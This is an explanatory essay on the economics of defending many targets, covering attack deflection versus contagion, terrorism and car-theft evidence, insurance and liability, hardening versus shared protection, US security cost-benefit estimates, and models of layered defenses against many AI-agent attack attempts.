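If attacks never spread, the owners waste money on locks. When the chance of spreading is 60 percent, they still buy locks mainly to divert the attacker, but the locks are worth buying because each successful attack does more damage. At 90 percent, an owner who expects the other to have no lock won't buy one either, because the attacker would attack the unlocked asset and probably reach both from there. Locks are worth buying for the pair when the chance of spreading is above 50 percent, but the owners may fail to buy them when it is above 70 percent.

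One owner's protection mainly pushes attacks onto other owners' targets if the attacker can see it, compares several targets before choosing, and is satisfied with hitting a different one. It mainly helps other owners if a break-in at one target opens a way into the next, or if the attacker can't tell which targets are protected. An attacker who can hit every target doesn't have to choose among them, so protecting one diverts few attacks to the others.

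*Contagion Risk and Network Design* (2015) studies an intelligent attacker whose attack can spread along the connections between individuals. Individuals left to protect themselves can spend too much or too little, and a designer can limit the resulting losses by choosing the right pattern of connections. For example, the owner of a company network might separate departments that rarely share data, so that each has more to gain from its own precautions.

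### Terrorists who changed targets

The installation of metal detectors at airports in the early 1970s is the best-known test of deflection in terrorism. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. It modeled the number of each type of attack as depending on earlier numbers of every type, then looked for changes after governments introduced new measures. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats, but other hostage-takings and assassinations increased. Stronger embassy defenses reduced the number of attackers who seized embassies and held hostages there, but assassinations rose.

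Sandler told the US National Science Foundation that the additional assassinations killed officials and military personnel outside the protected compounds. An earlier study by William Landes had found far fewer hijackings in the three years after US airports installed the detectors. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders later found that other complex attacks, such as kidnappings, replaced the hijackings one for one.

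CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, summarizes a review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley of five studies of airport security. On average, tighter security was followed by about 6.3 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per period. The review found no statistically significant effect on all attacks combined. Tighter security may still have been useful, because a hijacking can endanger far more people than a kidnapping. The five studies aren't fully independent, since four of them used data from between 1968 and 1988 and so cover many of the same events. None tested security measures introduced after 2001.

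Other evidence from terrorism also suggests that protecting some targets pushes attacks onto others. Mathews and Lowenberg cite a 2010 study by Brandt and Sandler, which found that as governments protected official and military targets better, terrorists attacked more businesses and private individuals. In 2003, an al Qaeda cell in Turkey gave up a plan to attack the US embassy because of its defenses and struck a less protected British consulate instead, according to START, a terrorism research consortium. This case shows attackers switching targets more directly than any of the statistics do, but one case can't show how common such switching is.

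### Hidden and advertised car trackers

Car owners in two countries used the same anti-theft device, Lojack, in different ways. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car, which the police or the company can track after a theft. In the United States, nothing on the car shows that it has one, so a thief has to consider that any car might.

*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (NBER, 1997) reports Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt's finding that Lojack protected everyone, including car owners who hadn't installed it. Every three units installed in central cities prevented about one theft a year. After Lojack's introduction, car theft fell by 50 percent in Boston, 35 percent in Newark and almost 20 percent in Los Angeles and Long Beach, although other causes may have contributed to these declines. Rates of other crimes didn't change appreciably, so there was little sign that car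 thieves had turned to them.

Lojack also made stealing cars riskier. Police recovered 95 percent of the stolen cars that had it, compared with about 60 percent of all stolen cars, and made arrests three times as often. In Los Angeles, the trackers led police to break up 53 workshops that dismantled stolen cars for parts.

In Mexico, Ford installed Lojack trackers in certain new models, starting with the Windstar in the state of Jalisco in 2001 and later expanding to nine models and four states. Its dealers advertised which models had the trackers, so thieves could recognize the protected cars and knew where to find the same models without them.

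Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, examined insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004. The study compared theft rates before and after the program, separately for states in the program and states outside it, allowing for existing trends in each state. The usual method of comparing the two groups with each other would exaggerate the benefit if thieves had moved from one group to the other.

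The risk of theft fell by 48 percent for protected cars, or an average of 119 fewer thefts a year. Thefts of the same models in states outside the program rose by 22 a year, so thefts moving elsewhere offset about 18 percent of the reduction. There was no clear sign that thieves switched to other models. This fits a trade in stolen parts, where a buyer who needs a door for one model can't use a door from another.

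Advertising the trackers thus harmed some unprotected owners, but most of the prevented thefts didn't reappear elsewhere in the data. In the lock example, the attacker always strikes someone, so the only lock in the neighborhood diverts every attack aimed at its owner to a neighbor. Many of the Mexican thieves apparently stole fewer cars instead of switching targets. In terms of Bier's model, their opportunity cost was high enough that better protection deterred some thefts altogether.

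Gonzalez-Navarro notes that earlier researchers had struggled to find clear evidence that crime moves from place to place. *Alarming Behavior*, a thesis on visible burglar alarms, found that alarms do divert burglars to homes without them, but concluded that their overall effect on society is probably positive. The size of the shift seems to depend on how easily attackers can substitute one crime or target for another. A kidnapping can serve a terrorist group's purpose as well as a hijacking, while a thief with an order for Ford parts has fewer alternatives.

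### Central allocation

A government that counts every owner's losses can avoid the security race, because it gains nothing by moving an attack from one citizen to another. Bier gives the example of an expensive technology that would make buildings invulnerable to terrorism but is used only in those with more than 100 stories. If terrorists moved on to buildings of 99 stories, the technology would be worth a lot to the owners of the tallest buildings but very little to the public. The government would have little reason to pay for it, even if those owners lobbied hard. Public money would do more good if terrorists cared only about a few famous buildings.

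Gonzalez-Navarro suggests making higher levels of government responsible for crimes that move easily, such as car theft. A state police force that judges itself by thefts within the state has no reason to care whether thieves move to another state.

Even under central control, decisions may not serve the country as a whole. Bier observes that a federal agency responsible for aviation may ignore the risks it shifts to railways, and that members of Congress from small states have no incentive to admit that their states are unlikely targets. *Resource Allocation for Homeland Defense* adds that the federal government relies on state and local agencies for information about risks and costs. Those agencies can exploit this reliance to obtain more money than they should.

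Keohane and Zeckhauser, in *Ecology of Terror Defense*, show that people's own efforts to avoid or reduce harm can help or hurt others, and can also weaken public policy. As Bier explains their argument, making New York safer may attract more people, which makes it a more attractive target. Under certain conditions, everyone ends up facing the same expected harm as before. Bier considers those conditions unrealistic, but thinks a weaker form of the effect could still reduce the benefit of public spending.

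Sometimes a central body can coordinate separate defenders without controlling them. *Information Design for Multiple Interdependent Defenders* (Zhou, Spivey and colleagues, 2023) studies agencies that patrol the same sites but care about different losses. It cites earlier work showing that lack of coordination can make results worse by an unlimited factor. In its example, a park office knows which of two species a poacher wants, and two patrol agencies each protect only one species. If the office tells both agencies everything, each ignores poachers who are after the other species.

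The office does better by telling each agency only whether the poacher might want the other agency's species. An agency that remains unsure whether its own species is at risk keeps patrolling, which helps the other agency. With the probabilities given for each type of poacher, the expected loss falls from 3.0 to 2.2, about a quarter. The published calculation swaps those probabilities and shows a fall of almost half.

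### Insurance

Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2004), in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, argue that government subsidies for terrorism insurance can be useful when protecting one target deflects attacks to others. Insurance can make owners careless, which is usually a concern, but in this case it discourages them from protecting themselves at their neighbors' expense. Lakdawalla and Zanjani add that visible caution can damage national prestige if it looks like giving in to terrorists.

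In the original lock example, suppose one insurer covers both assets in full and charges each owner 5. Two locks would save the insurer only 2, so it wouldn't offer discounts large enough to cover their total price of 6. The owners would then have no reason to waste money on locks. But if each owner had a different insurer, a lock would save the buyer's insurer 5 or 6 by sending the attacker to the other company's customer. Both insurers would offer discounts, and both owners would buy locks again.

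Bier argues that a company insuring buildings against terrorism bears a larger share of all losses than a typical building owner does, so its discounts can better reflect what a precaution is worth to society.

The same reasoning favors more protection when attacks spread. An insurer that covered both airlines would expect to pay 560 in claims if neither screened and nothing if both did, so it could afford to pay for all the screening. Two separate insurers would have the same difficulty as the airlines.

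### Liability and minimum standards

Liability can make owners pay for the harm their carelessness causes others. If an airline that accepted a bomb had to pay for the damage wherever it exploded, screening would cost it 90 and not screening would cost at least 280. Both airlines would then screen, provided that investigators could trace where the bag came from.

To discourage deflection, a court would have to reverse the rule and make the careful owner compensate the careless one. The first owner to buy a lock raises the other's expected loss from 5 to 10. If the buyer had to pay that extra 5 in compensation, the lock would cost 8 in total, more than the 5 the buyer could expect to lose without it.

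In *Optimal Liability for Terrorism*, Lakdawalla and Talley reach a similar conclusion from a more general model. An ideal liability rule exists, but it often requires unlikely defendants to pay damages to unlikely plaintiffs, so courts could hardly establish it under existing law. They prefer a shared public insurance pool for potential targets, combined with direct compensation for victims.

Minimum standards also work better when the problem is contagion than when it is deflection. Requiring both airlines to screen would produce the better equilibrium, but requiring both owners to buy the original locks would only make the wasteful spending compulsory. A standard that covers only some targets can also send attackers to the exempt ones.

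When tipping is possible, a government may not need to require or subsidize protection for everyone. If it paid one of the two airlines slightly more than 10 towards its screening costs, that airline would screen regardless of what the other did. The other would then screen without a subsidy, and the total cost would fall from 560 to 180.

Hidden protection needs a larger subsidy because the buyer gets so little of the benefit. Ayres and Levitt estimated that a Lojack owner and the owner's insurer together receive less than 10 percent of the total benefit, so people buy far too few trackers. Some insurers offered discounts for trackers, but these were much too small to correct the problem. Governments can also regulate what thieves can learn about a device, which influences whether it protects or harms other owners. If Ford had put trackers in an undisclosed selection of cars of every model,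 Mexican thieves could not have been sure of avoiding them by choosing a different state or model.

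## What it costs to harden everything, and when shared protection is cheaper

A government that controls every target can avoid the security race between separate owners, but it still has to pay for hardening each one. If the targets are identical and the attacker can see the defenses, hardening only some of them achieves nothing, because the attacker will strike one of the others.

### How the cost grows with the number of targets

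As an illustration, suppose a defender has *N* sites, each worth *V* to both sides, and spending *c* on a site cuts an attack's success probability there to e^(−*c*). The attacker strikes once. To hold the expected loss to *L*, the defender has to spend ln(*V*/*L*) on every site, which comes to

*N* ln(*V*/*L*).

Protecting twice as many sites costs twice as much, even though the attacker still strikes only one. If each site is worth 100, holding the loss to 10 costs 2.3 for one site, 23 for ten and 230 for a hundred. With 40 or more sites, the spending plus the remaining loss exceeds 100, which is the most the defender could lose by doing nothing.

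A defender who wants to minimize the sum of spending and expected loss will therefore accept a larger loss when there are more sites. The total is *Nc* + *V*e^(−*c*), which is lowest when the expected loss, *V*e^(−*c*), has fallen to *N*. Beyond that point, more hardening at every site costs more than it saves. If *V* is no larger than *N*, any hardening costs more than it saves, so the best policy is to defend nothing. The table shows the best policy when each site is worth 100.

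| Number of sites | Spending per site | Total spending | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.61 | 4.6 | 1 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 23.0 | 10 | 33.0 |
| 37 | 0.99 | 36.8 | 37 | 73.8 |
| 70 | 0.36 | 25.0 | 70 | 95.0 |
| 100 or more | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Total spending peaks at about 37 sites and then falls as the defender gives up on preventing most of the loss.

The cutoff depends on the price of hardening. If each unit of hardening costs $1 million and a successful attack costs $100 million, hardening stops being worthwhile at 100 sites. If the price drops to $100,000, the cutoff rises to 1,000.

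The best policy for very many identical targets is the same in Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson's model, where the defender doesn't know which target the attacker prefers.

### When only a few targets matter

Hardening can still be worthwhile if a few sites are much more valuable than the rest. Suppose one site is worth 100 and a thousand others are worth 20 each. Spending 1.6 on the large site reduces the expected loss from 100 to 20. Reducing the loss further would require hardening all 1,001 sites, so the defender should stop there, with a total cost of 21.6 (the remaining expected loss of 20 plus the 1.6 spent).

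Bier also considers one special asset among many ordinary ones. If the attacker is more likely to strike the special asset than any other, a defender with enough ordinary assets should act as if only the special one were worth protecting. For example, a country may have one large water system in its capital and many small ones elsewhere. Even if the attacker is as willing to hit a small system as the large one, any particular small town is very unlikely to be attacked.

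The likelihood of an attack matters most in this result. The special asset can deserve all the protection even if the defender values it less than the others. If the attacker is no more likely to choose it than any other asset, the best policy may be to protect nothing, even if the defender values it far more than the rest. Bier calls defending large numbers of individual assets "a hopeless task" and suggests that governments may need to persuade the public that some attacks are unavoidable or less than catastrophic, so that they can concentrate on the most serious risks.

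A real country has a very large number of targets. In *Assessing Measures Designed to Protect the Homeland*, the political scientist Mueller (2010) puts the number of commercial buildings in the United States at about five million, compared with the 77,069 entries in the government's National Asset Database in 2006. Officials had also listed about 200 especially important bridges for protection. An attacker who found those bridges too well guarded could choose among some 590,000 highway overpasses, and destroying a junction where several cross might do more harm than destroying one of the listed bridges.

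Mueller therefore recommends comparing any plan to protect targets with the policy in the last row of the table, which is to do nothing and use the money saved to rebuild and compensate victims. Mueller acknowledges that this policy suits buildings better than people, and the comparison has to include the emotional harm of an attack.

Mueller gives two reasons to expect little from hardening. A determined attacker can move on to another target. An amateur may choose whatever is nearby. A man who planned to bomb a shopping mall in Rockford, Illinois, chose his target this way. Hardening one mall wouldn't deflect many such attackers to other targets, but it would rarely stop one either, because the chance of an attack on any given mall is close to zero.

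Deflection can still help if the next target is less valuable. In Israel, some suicide bombers who found shopping malls well protected blew themselves up in the street instead, and Israelis counted this as a gain because they believed fewer people died. Mueller doubts that such deflection generally helps, since people are often packed more closely on a sidewalk than in a mall.

### Protection that covers every target

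Shared protection lowers the risk to all targets. In one of Powell's settings, the defender can divide its money between protecting individual sites and funding border defense, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protect every site if they succeed. An attacker has to get past this shared protection before facing the defenses at the chosen site.

Suppose, in the illustration with *N* equal sites, that each unit of shared spending multiplies the attacker's chance of getting that far by e^(−*k*). If the defender spends *s* on shared protection and *c* on each site, the expected loss is

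*V*e^(−*ks* − *c*).

One unit of spending lowers the logarithm of the loss by *k* if it goes to shared protection, and by 1/*N* if it is divided among *N* sites to harden them. Shared protection therefore reduces the loss more per unit spent when *N* is larger than 1/*k*.

Shared protection can be cheaper even if it is quite weak. If *k* is 0.05, one unit of it reduces the expected loss by only about 5 percent, whereas one unit of hardening reduces the loss at a single site by 63 percent. Shared protection is still cheaper for any defender with more than 20 sites. The table shows the cost of cutting the expected loss from 100 to 10 with each method.

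| Number of sites | Hardening alone | Shared protection alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 46 |
| 20 | 46 | 46 |
| 100 | 230 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 2,303 | 46 |

A defender minimizing the sum of its spending and expected loss would buy 32 units of shared protection and accept an expected loss of 20, for a total cost of 52. These figures are the same even with a thousand sites, where hardening isn't worth buying.

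The same arithmetic applies to deterrence. If the attacker's opportunity cost is 10, the defender can prevent the attack by reducing the attacker's expected gain to 10 at every site. With a hundred sites, this costs 46 through shared protection but 230 through hardening, which is more than the defender would lose in the attack.

Shared protection also doesn't deflect attacks from one of the defender's targets to another, because it reduces the attacker's expected gain by the same proportion at all of them. It may send attackers to other countries, though. Mueller thinks making the United States difficult to enter could conceivably do this, but that hardening targets inside the country could not, because too many attractive targets would remain.

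However, shared protection only works against attackers who have to pass through it. Border guards can't stop someone who already lives in the country, and Mueller considered such people the main terrorist threat to the United States in 2010. Intelligence and police work can also reach attackers inside the country. *The Ecology of Terror Defense*, by Keohane and Zeckhauser, includes a model that treats terrorists' capacity as a stock to be controlled, like accumulated pollution. A government can reduce this stock without knowing which building the terrorists would have chosen.

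### Why the best defense is usually a mix

If all the sites are equal and both formulas hold at every level of spending, the defender should buy only hardening or only shared protection, whichever is cheaper. A mix is better when the sites differ in value, because the first money spent on hardening has to cover only the most valuable ones.

Suppose the defender of the earlier four targets, worth 100, 60, 30 and 10, has a budget of 5 and can also buy shared protection with a *k* of 0.4. It should first spend 1.20 on hardening the top target and 0.69 on the second, which lowers the expected loss from an attack on either to 30, the same as for the third. Further hardening would have to be split among all three, so each unit would lower the logarithm of the loss by only a third, compared with 0.4 for shared protection. The remaining 3.1 should therefore go to shared protection, which reduces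 the expected loss to 8.7. Spending the whole budget on hardening would leave a loss of 10.7.

Shared protection can also have diminishing returns. Border officers may catch the careless smugglers first and find each remaining one harder to stop. Suppose that a share 4/(4 + *s*) of attackers gets through when the defender spends *s* on the border, so that 4 units stop half of them, 12 stop three-quarters and 36 stop nine-tenths. One more unit spent on the border lowers the logarithm of the loss by about 1/(4 + *s*). Hardening *N* equal sites lowers it by 1/*N* per unit, so the defender should fund the border until *s* reaches *N* − 4 and spend the rest on hardening.

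With 20 sites worth 100 each and a budget of 30, the border should get 16 units and each site 0.7.

| Use of the budget | Attackers who pass the border | Success at a site | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on hardening | 100% | 22% | 22.3 |
| All on the border | 12% | 100% | 11.8 |
| 16 on the border, 14 on hardening | 20% | 50% | 9.9 |

With only five sites, the border would get 1 unit. With a hundred, it would get the whole budget.

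### Comparing unlike kinds of protection

In practice, it is hard to compare the benefit of a stronger wall with that of a lower chance that someone smuggles a weapon across the border. Haphuriwat and Bier (2011) built a model for such comparisons in *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection*. Their "overarching protection" includes border security and intelligence, as well as public health and emergency response, which can limit the damage after an attack. The model covers deliberate attacks and natural disasters.

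Haphuriwat and Bier applied the model to critical assets in Wisconsin and found that the optimal allocation was in some cases substantially better than the historical budget. The optimal allocation can't do worse by the model's own measure, so the useful finding is the size of the improvement.

Natural disasters can change which kind of protection is the better buy. Suppose attacks and floods each account for half of a state's expected losses. A border program that reduces losses from attacks by 5 percent reduces total losses by only 2.5 percent. An emergency service that costs the same and reduces both kinds of loss by 3 percent is the better choice, although it reduces losses from attacks by less.

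The illustrations suggest that hardening has the advantage when it is cheap, when a few targets account for most of the possible loss, or when attackers can avoid any shared barrier. Shared protection has the advantage when many targets are about equally attractive and the attackers are few enough to find. The cost of hardening depends mainly on the number of targets, while the cost of investigating plots depends mainly on the number of plots.

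### Did US security spending pay for itself?

Mueller and a civil engineer, Mark Stewart, later asked how many attacks the increase in US security spending after September 2001 would have to prevent to be worth its cost (Mueller and Stewart 2011, *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*). By 2009, the increase had reached $75 billion a year, of which $50 billion went to federal homeland security, $15 billion to intelligence, and $10 billion to state and local governments' security spending.

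They calculate the yearly benefit of security as the number of attacks that would otherwise succeed, multiplied by the loss from each and by the proportion of that risk which the spending removes. Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives the break-even rate:

attacks per year = cost of security / (loss per attack × reduction in risk).

Mueller and Stewart assume that older security measures and a more watchful public had already removed 50 percent of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45 percent. For attacks that each cause $100 million in losses, the break-even rate is $75 billion / ($100 million × 0.45), or 1,667 a year. The new spending would prevent 45 percent of these, or 750.

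| Loss per attack | Example | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Small bombing | 1,667 a year |
| $5 billion | London bombings, 2005 | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | September 11 | 5 every 6 years |
| $1 trillion | Nuclear bomb at a port | 1 every 6 years |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal, New York | 1 every 30 years |

Several of the assumptions favor the spending. The $75 billion leaves out private security, airport delays and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the London bombings probably cost less than the $5 billion assumed. Crediting the new spending with only 45 percent of the risk reduction works against it, but even if it had removed all the risk, it would have needed to prevent 15 attacks like the London bombings every year to justify its cost.

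The value placed on human life affects the estimated cost of some attacks more than others. A study for the Department of Homeland Security proposed valuing each death from terrorism at twice the usual $6 million to $7 million. This would raise the estimated cost of September 11 by only about a tenth, because most of that cost came from economic disruption and physical damage. It would raise the estimate for a shooting much more, because most of the loss is in deaths and injuries.

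These totals combine hardening with shared protection, so they can't show which was the better buy. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) comes closer by looking at the FBI alone, which spent about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism and was following up more than 5,000 tips a day. If this work removed 90 percent of the risk, it would pay for itself if it prevented about six attacks a year like the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, each costing $500 million, or if an attack on the scale of September 11 would otherwise happen once every 60 years.

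Federal air marshals and full-body airport scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's counterterrorism work. Mueller and Stewart judge that the marshals and scanners reduce risk very little compared with the alternatives. The scanners deal only with hijackings and bombs carried on the body, while FBI agents can investigate any kind of plot and move to a new one as threats change. The comparison supports shared protection, although the 90 percent figure is a generous assumption.

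Mueller and Stewart consider stronger cockpit doors cost-effective. But in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), they estimate that a successful attack on a typical office building would have to be a thousand times more likely for protective measures there to be worth their cost.

Insurance prices also suggest that the risk to a single building is small. In 2009, the median terrorism premium for a property worth $303 million was $9,541, which implies about a one in 32,000 chance of total loss each year. But the federal government had agreed to share insurers' terrorism losses, so the premium may understate the full risk.

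### Rare, very large attacks

The break-even table treats each size of attack separately, but a country faces the risk of all of them at once. If the extra $75 billion cuts risk by 45 percent, it pays for itself only when expected losses from attacks of all sizes would otherwise total at least about $167 billion a year. Ten small bombings a year would account for $1 billion of that, and a 1 percent yearly chance of a $5 trillion nuclear attack would account for $50 billion.

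The conclusion therefore depends heavily on catastrophes for which there is no record. Mueller and Stewart answer that anyone worried about nuclear terrorism should spend money on preventing it specifically, rather than tens of billions a year on general protection. This is a good argument against barriers around buildings, which would do little against a nuclear explosion, but a weaker one against border control and intelligence, which might uncover nuclear plots as well as ordinary ones.

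The evidence is better for attacks as large as September 11. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) analyzes 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. Their sizes follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large events are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. On this basis, the estimated chance of at least one attack as deadly as September 11 during those 40 years was between 11 and 35 percent. That is likely enough that the calculation should include such an attack.

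Including it still doesn't justify the whole $75 billion. If the rate had been constant, those percentages would mean one such attack somewhere in the world every 90 to 340 years. Even if every one struck the United States, the rate would be at least 75 times too low to justify that spending. For the FBI's budget, the higher estimate is within a factor of two of the break-even rate, before counting smaller attacks. The rate without any security would also be higher, since police and intelligence agencies were already preventing some attacks in those years.

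### Attacks that never happened

Terrorism may also be rare because security spending works. Mueller and Stewart's formula counts both deterred attacks and attacks the police stop as benefits, but nobody can observe how many attacks were deterred. In the twelve years after September 11, 54 cases came to light in which Islamist terrorists planned or committed violence in the United States, killing 19 people in total. The country had heavy security, so we can't tell from these figures what would have happened without it.

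Mueller and Stewart offer indirect evidence that the security measures adopted after September 11 deterred few attacks. Few plots emerged in the months just after September 11, before most of the measures were in place. Officials often claimed to have stopped plots that they couldn't disclose, but when *Washington Post* reporter Dana Priest asked for even general descriptions, they provided none. The measures would have to be preventing more than 3,000 deaths a year for the risk of death from terrorism without them to reach one in 100,000 a year, a level that regulators often treat as the border of unacceptable risk.

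Terrorists who targeted the US military inside the United States usually chose recruiting offices in cities over well-guarded bases. This suggests that hardening the bases moved some attacks elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that policing does the same, because a plotter risks arrest whichever target he chooses.

*Risk Reduction and Deterrence* examines whether a defender of critical infrastructure can minimize risk and maximize deterrence at the same time. In the basic model with a fixed budget, the minmax allocation does both. These aims can conflict when the same money also guards against natural disasters. In the earlier example of an attack and an epidemic, the defender moved money to the third target to limit the harm from disease, which raised the attacker's expected gain from 29 to 36.5. An attacker with an opportunity cost of 33 would now attack, though the minmax allocation would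 have deterred it.

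## When the attacker can strike many targets at once

The advice to leave many equal sites undefended assumes the attacker strikes only once. In a campaign that came to light in September 2026, an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to break into at least 440 servers at 395 identified organizations in 48 countries, according to the security firm GreyNoise. All the servers ran PaperCut, a program that manages office printing. At one point the agents breached 11 organizations in 26 seconds (Abdullahi, *AI Agents Breached 11 Organizations in 26 Seconds*, 2026).

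### Strikes on every target

If the attacker strikes all four targets in the earlier illustration, worth 100, 60, 30 and 10, the defender wants to minimize the total loss instead of the largest single loss. The minmax allocation is still best, because under the exponential formula, when the defended targets have equal expected losses, further spending reduces the loss by the same amount at each of them. But the expected loss rises from 29 to about 97, with 29 each from A, B and C and 10 from D.

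If hardening works better at some targets than at others, the best allocation can change with the number of strikes. At the earlier plant, the pump is harder to protect than the control room. Against one strike, the defender should put 2 of its 3 units into the pump and 1 into the control room. If each target is worth 100 and the attacker strikes both, the best split is about 1.54 for the pump and 1.46 for the control room. The expected loss is then about 46 at the pump and 23 at the control room. The total is about 70, compared with 74 under the first split.

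The best position for a guard may also change when the attacker can strike more targets. In an example from *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014), an attacker with one strike always prefers the first of two targets, even when it is guarded, so the defender puts the only guard there. An attacker with two strikes hits both, so the guard should move to the second target, where an unguarded attack would do the defender twice as much harm.

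With many equal sites, giving the attacker extra strikes can change the defender's whole policy. The table shows the best defense of 1,000 sites worth 100 each, with the same returns to hardening as in the four-target illustration.

| Number of strikes | Spending per site | Total spending | Expected loss | Total cost | Cost with no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
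| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 2.30 | 2,303 | 1,000 | 3,303 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 4,605 | 1,000 | 5,605 | 100,000 |

Hardening becomes worthwhile once the attacker has more than ten strikes. When the attacker strikes every site, the defender should spend about 4.6 on each, as if it were the only site.

When an attacker can strike many sites at once, hardening one site no longer deflects attacks to the others, because the attacker was going to strike them anyway. The security race between separate owners also ends. In the earlier lock example, a lock that costs 3 now reduces its buyer's expected loss only from 10 to 8, so neither owner buys one. Where hardening is worth its cost, owners who consider only their own losses will spend as much as a government would want them to, unless a break-in at one site can spread to others.

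An attacker with fewer strikes than targets has to choose among them, so the defender can still influence which ones are attacked. Another example in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* has three targets, one guard and an attacker with two strikes. The defender loses 11 from an attack on the first target, or 10 if the guard is there. The defender loses 3 from an attack on either of the others, or nothing if the guard is there. The attacker gains most from the first target when none is guarded.

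If the attacker knows the odds before striking, the guard should stand at the first target two-thirds of the time. This makes all three targets equally attractive, and under the usual assumption about ties, the attacker strikes the other two. The defender's expected loss is 5. If the two sides choose simultaneously, the guard can't influence the attacker's choice and protects only the second and third targets. The attacker then always strikes the first target and one of the others, and the expected loss is 12.5.

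### Attackers with limited budgets

Lee Quan (2007), in *Effective Cost Allocation for Deterrence of Terrorists*, studies an attacker who sees the defenses of two targets and can divide a budget between them. The attacker is punished for each failed attack. When the targets are otherwise alike, an attacker with a small budget strikes only the less defended one, while an attacker with a large budget strikes both.

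Suppose the attacker gains 10 from each success and loses 5 from each failure, and the defender has spent 1 unit on each of two targets. Under Lee Quan's formula for success, an attacker with 1 unit expects to gain 1.9 by putting it all into one target and to lose 2.7 by splitting it. With 6 units, the attacker expects to gain 9.9 from attacking one target and 17.2 from attacking both. Splitting becomes the better choice above about 2.9 units. Cheaper attacks can therefore lead an attacker to strike every target instead of choosing one.

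*Modeling a Multitarget Attacker–Defender Game with Budget Constraints* (*Decision Analysis*, 2017) extends the problem to many targets and applies the model to data on infrastructure and urban areas. As its budget grows, the attacker concentrates less on the most valuable target and strikes more of the others. A defender with a small budget should put a larger share of it into the most valuable target.

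In the 2017 model, a defender who plans for one strike when several are coming can also suffer higher expected losses. The increase is about 4 at the plant with the pump and the control room, but zero in the four-target illustration, where the same allocation is best either way.

All these calculations add up the losses at separate targets, which can be wrong for a connected system such as a power grid. Wang and Shroff (2017), in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, allow for both several strikes and losses that don't simply add up. They show that some of these games can be solved quickly, while others are NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient method always solves them.

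### Many attempts at one target

An attacker can also strike the same target more than once. Extra strikes help more when they differ from one another. Suppose one attempt has a 1 percent chance of success. If the attacker sends 100 copies of the same attack, the chance that any succeeds is still about 1 percent, because defenses that stop one copy will stop them all. If the 100 attempts differ enough to be independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the next one's chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63 percent.

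Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, observes that attempts by worms and botnets, which spread or repeat an attack automatically, usually all succeed or all fail against a given target. AI agents might be creative enough to make their attempts independent. Lohn asks whether layered defenses, such as a password, a firewall and a system that looks for unusual activity, could withstand attacks by these agents.

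In Lohn's first model, an attempt has to get through all *n* layers, and each layer independently fails to stop it with probability *p*. One attempt therefore succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ, and the chance of at least one breach in *N* independent attempts is

*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)^*N*.

If each layer fails 43 percent of the time, ten layers keep the chance of a breach in five attempts to about 0.1 percent. Each tenfold rise in the number of attempts takes only 2.7 more layers to offset, so the defender needs about 26 layers to keep the same risk against five million attempts. So few are needed because each added layer cuts every attempt's chance of success by 57 percent, while each added attempt gives the attacker only one more small chance.

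The exponential formula for hardening has the same property. With the same returns as before, hardening a target by 6.9 more units offsets a thousandfold increase in attempts.

The number of layers a defender must add depends heavily on how often each one fails. If each fails 10 percent of the time, one more layer offsets a tenfold increase in attempts, but if each fails 90 percent of the time, offsetting the same increase takes 22 more. Lohn also warns that a defender may not be able to keep adding layers, because they can slow down computers, annoy users and cost money.

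The result depends even more on the layers failing independently, because a rare weakness shared by all of them matters much more when there are many attempts. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of obtaining an administrator's password that opens every layer. With five attempts, the chance of a breach this way is about five in a million. With five million attempts, it is more than 99 percent, however many layers there are.

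The PaperCut attacks offer a little evidence about layered defenses. SC Media, citing GreyNoise's findings, reports that the attacker gained full administrative control of the internal network at only 12 organizations, about 3 percent of those identified. Inner defenses may have stopped the attacker at many of the others, but the attacker may also have tried less hard there.

### Detecting the attacker in time

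Layers can also help by delaying an attacker until the defender notices. In Lohn's second model, the defender detects an intruder at rate λ, and each layer takes time τ to break. The chance of getting through one layer unnoticed is e^(−λτ), which replaces *p* in the formula for a breach.

If λτ is 1, holding the chance of a breach to 0.1 percent takes 21 layers against a million attempts and 35 against a trillion. If AI doubles the speed of both sides, λτ stays the same, but attackers can make twice as many attempts in the same time. One extra layer more than offsets this.

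The defender is much worse off if the attackers speed up and detection does not. If the attackers break each layer in half the time, λτ falls to 0.5. The 21 layers would then let through about 28 of the million attempts, and the defender would need about twice as many layers to restore the original protection.

Lohn doesn't predict which side will gain more speed. Some steps in an attack are hard to speed up. For example, an attacker who sends a phishing email has to wait for a person to respond, and the network limits how fast an intruder can copy files. Defenders can slow attacks down by requiring human approval for risky actions or locking accounts after failed logins. Many attackers already move slowly to avoid setting off alerts.

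### Attackers that learn

An attacker who learns can get through the layers over several attempts instead of all at once. In the extreme case, each layer stops only the attacker's first probe, so the attacker gets through 15 layers in 30 attempts. More generally, if an attempt breaks a layer with probability *p* and the layer then stays broken, the attacker fails an average of *n*(1 − *p*)/*p* times before breaking all *n* layers.

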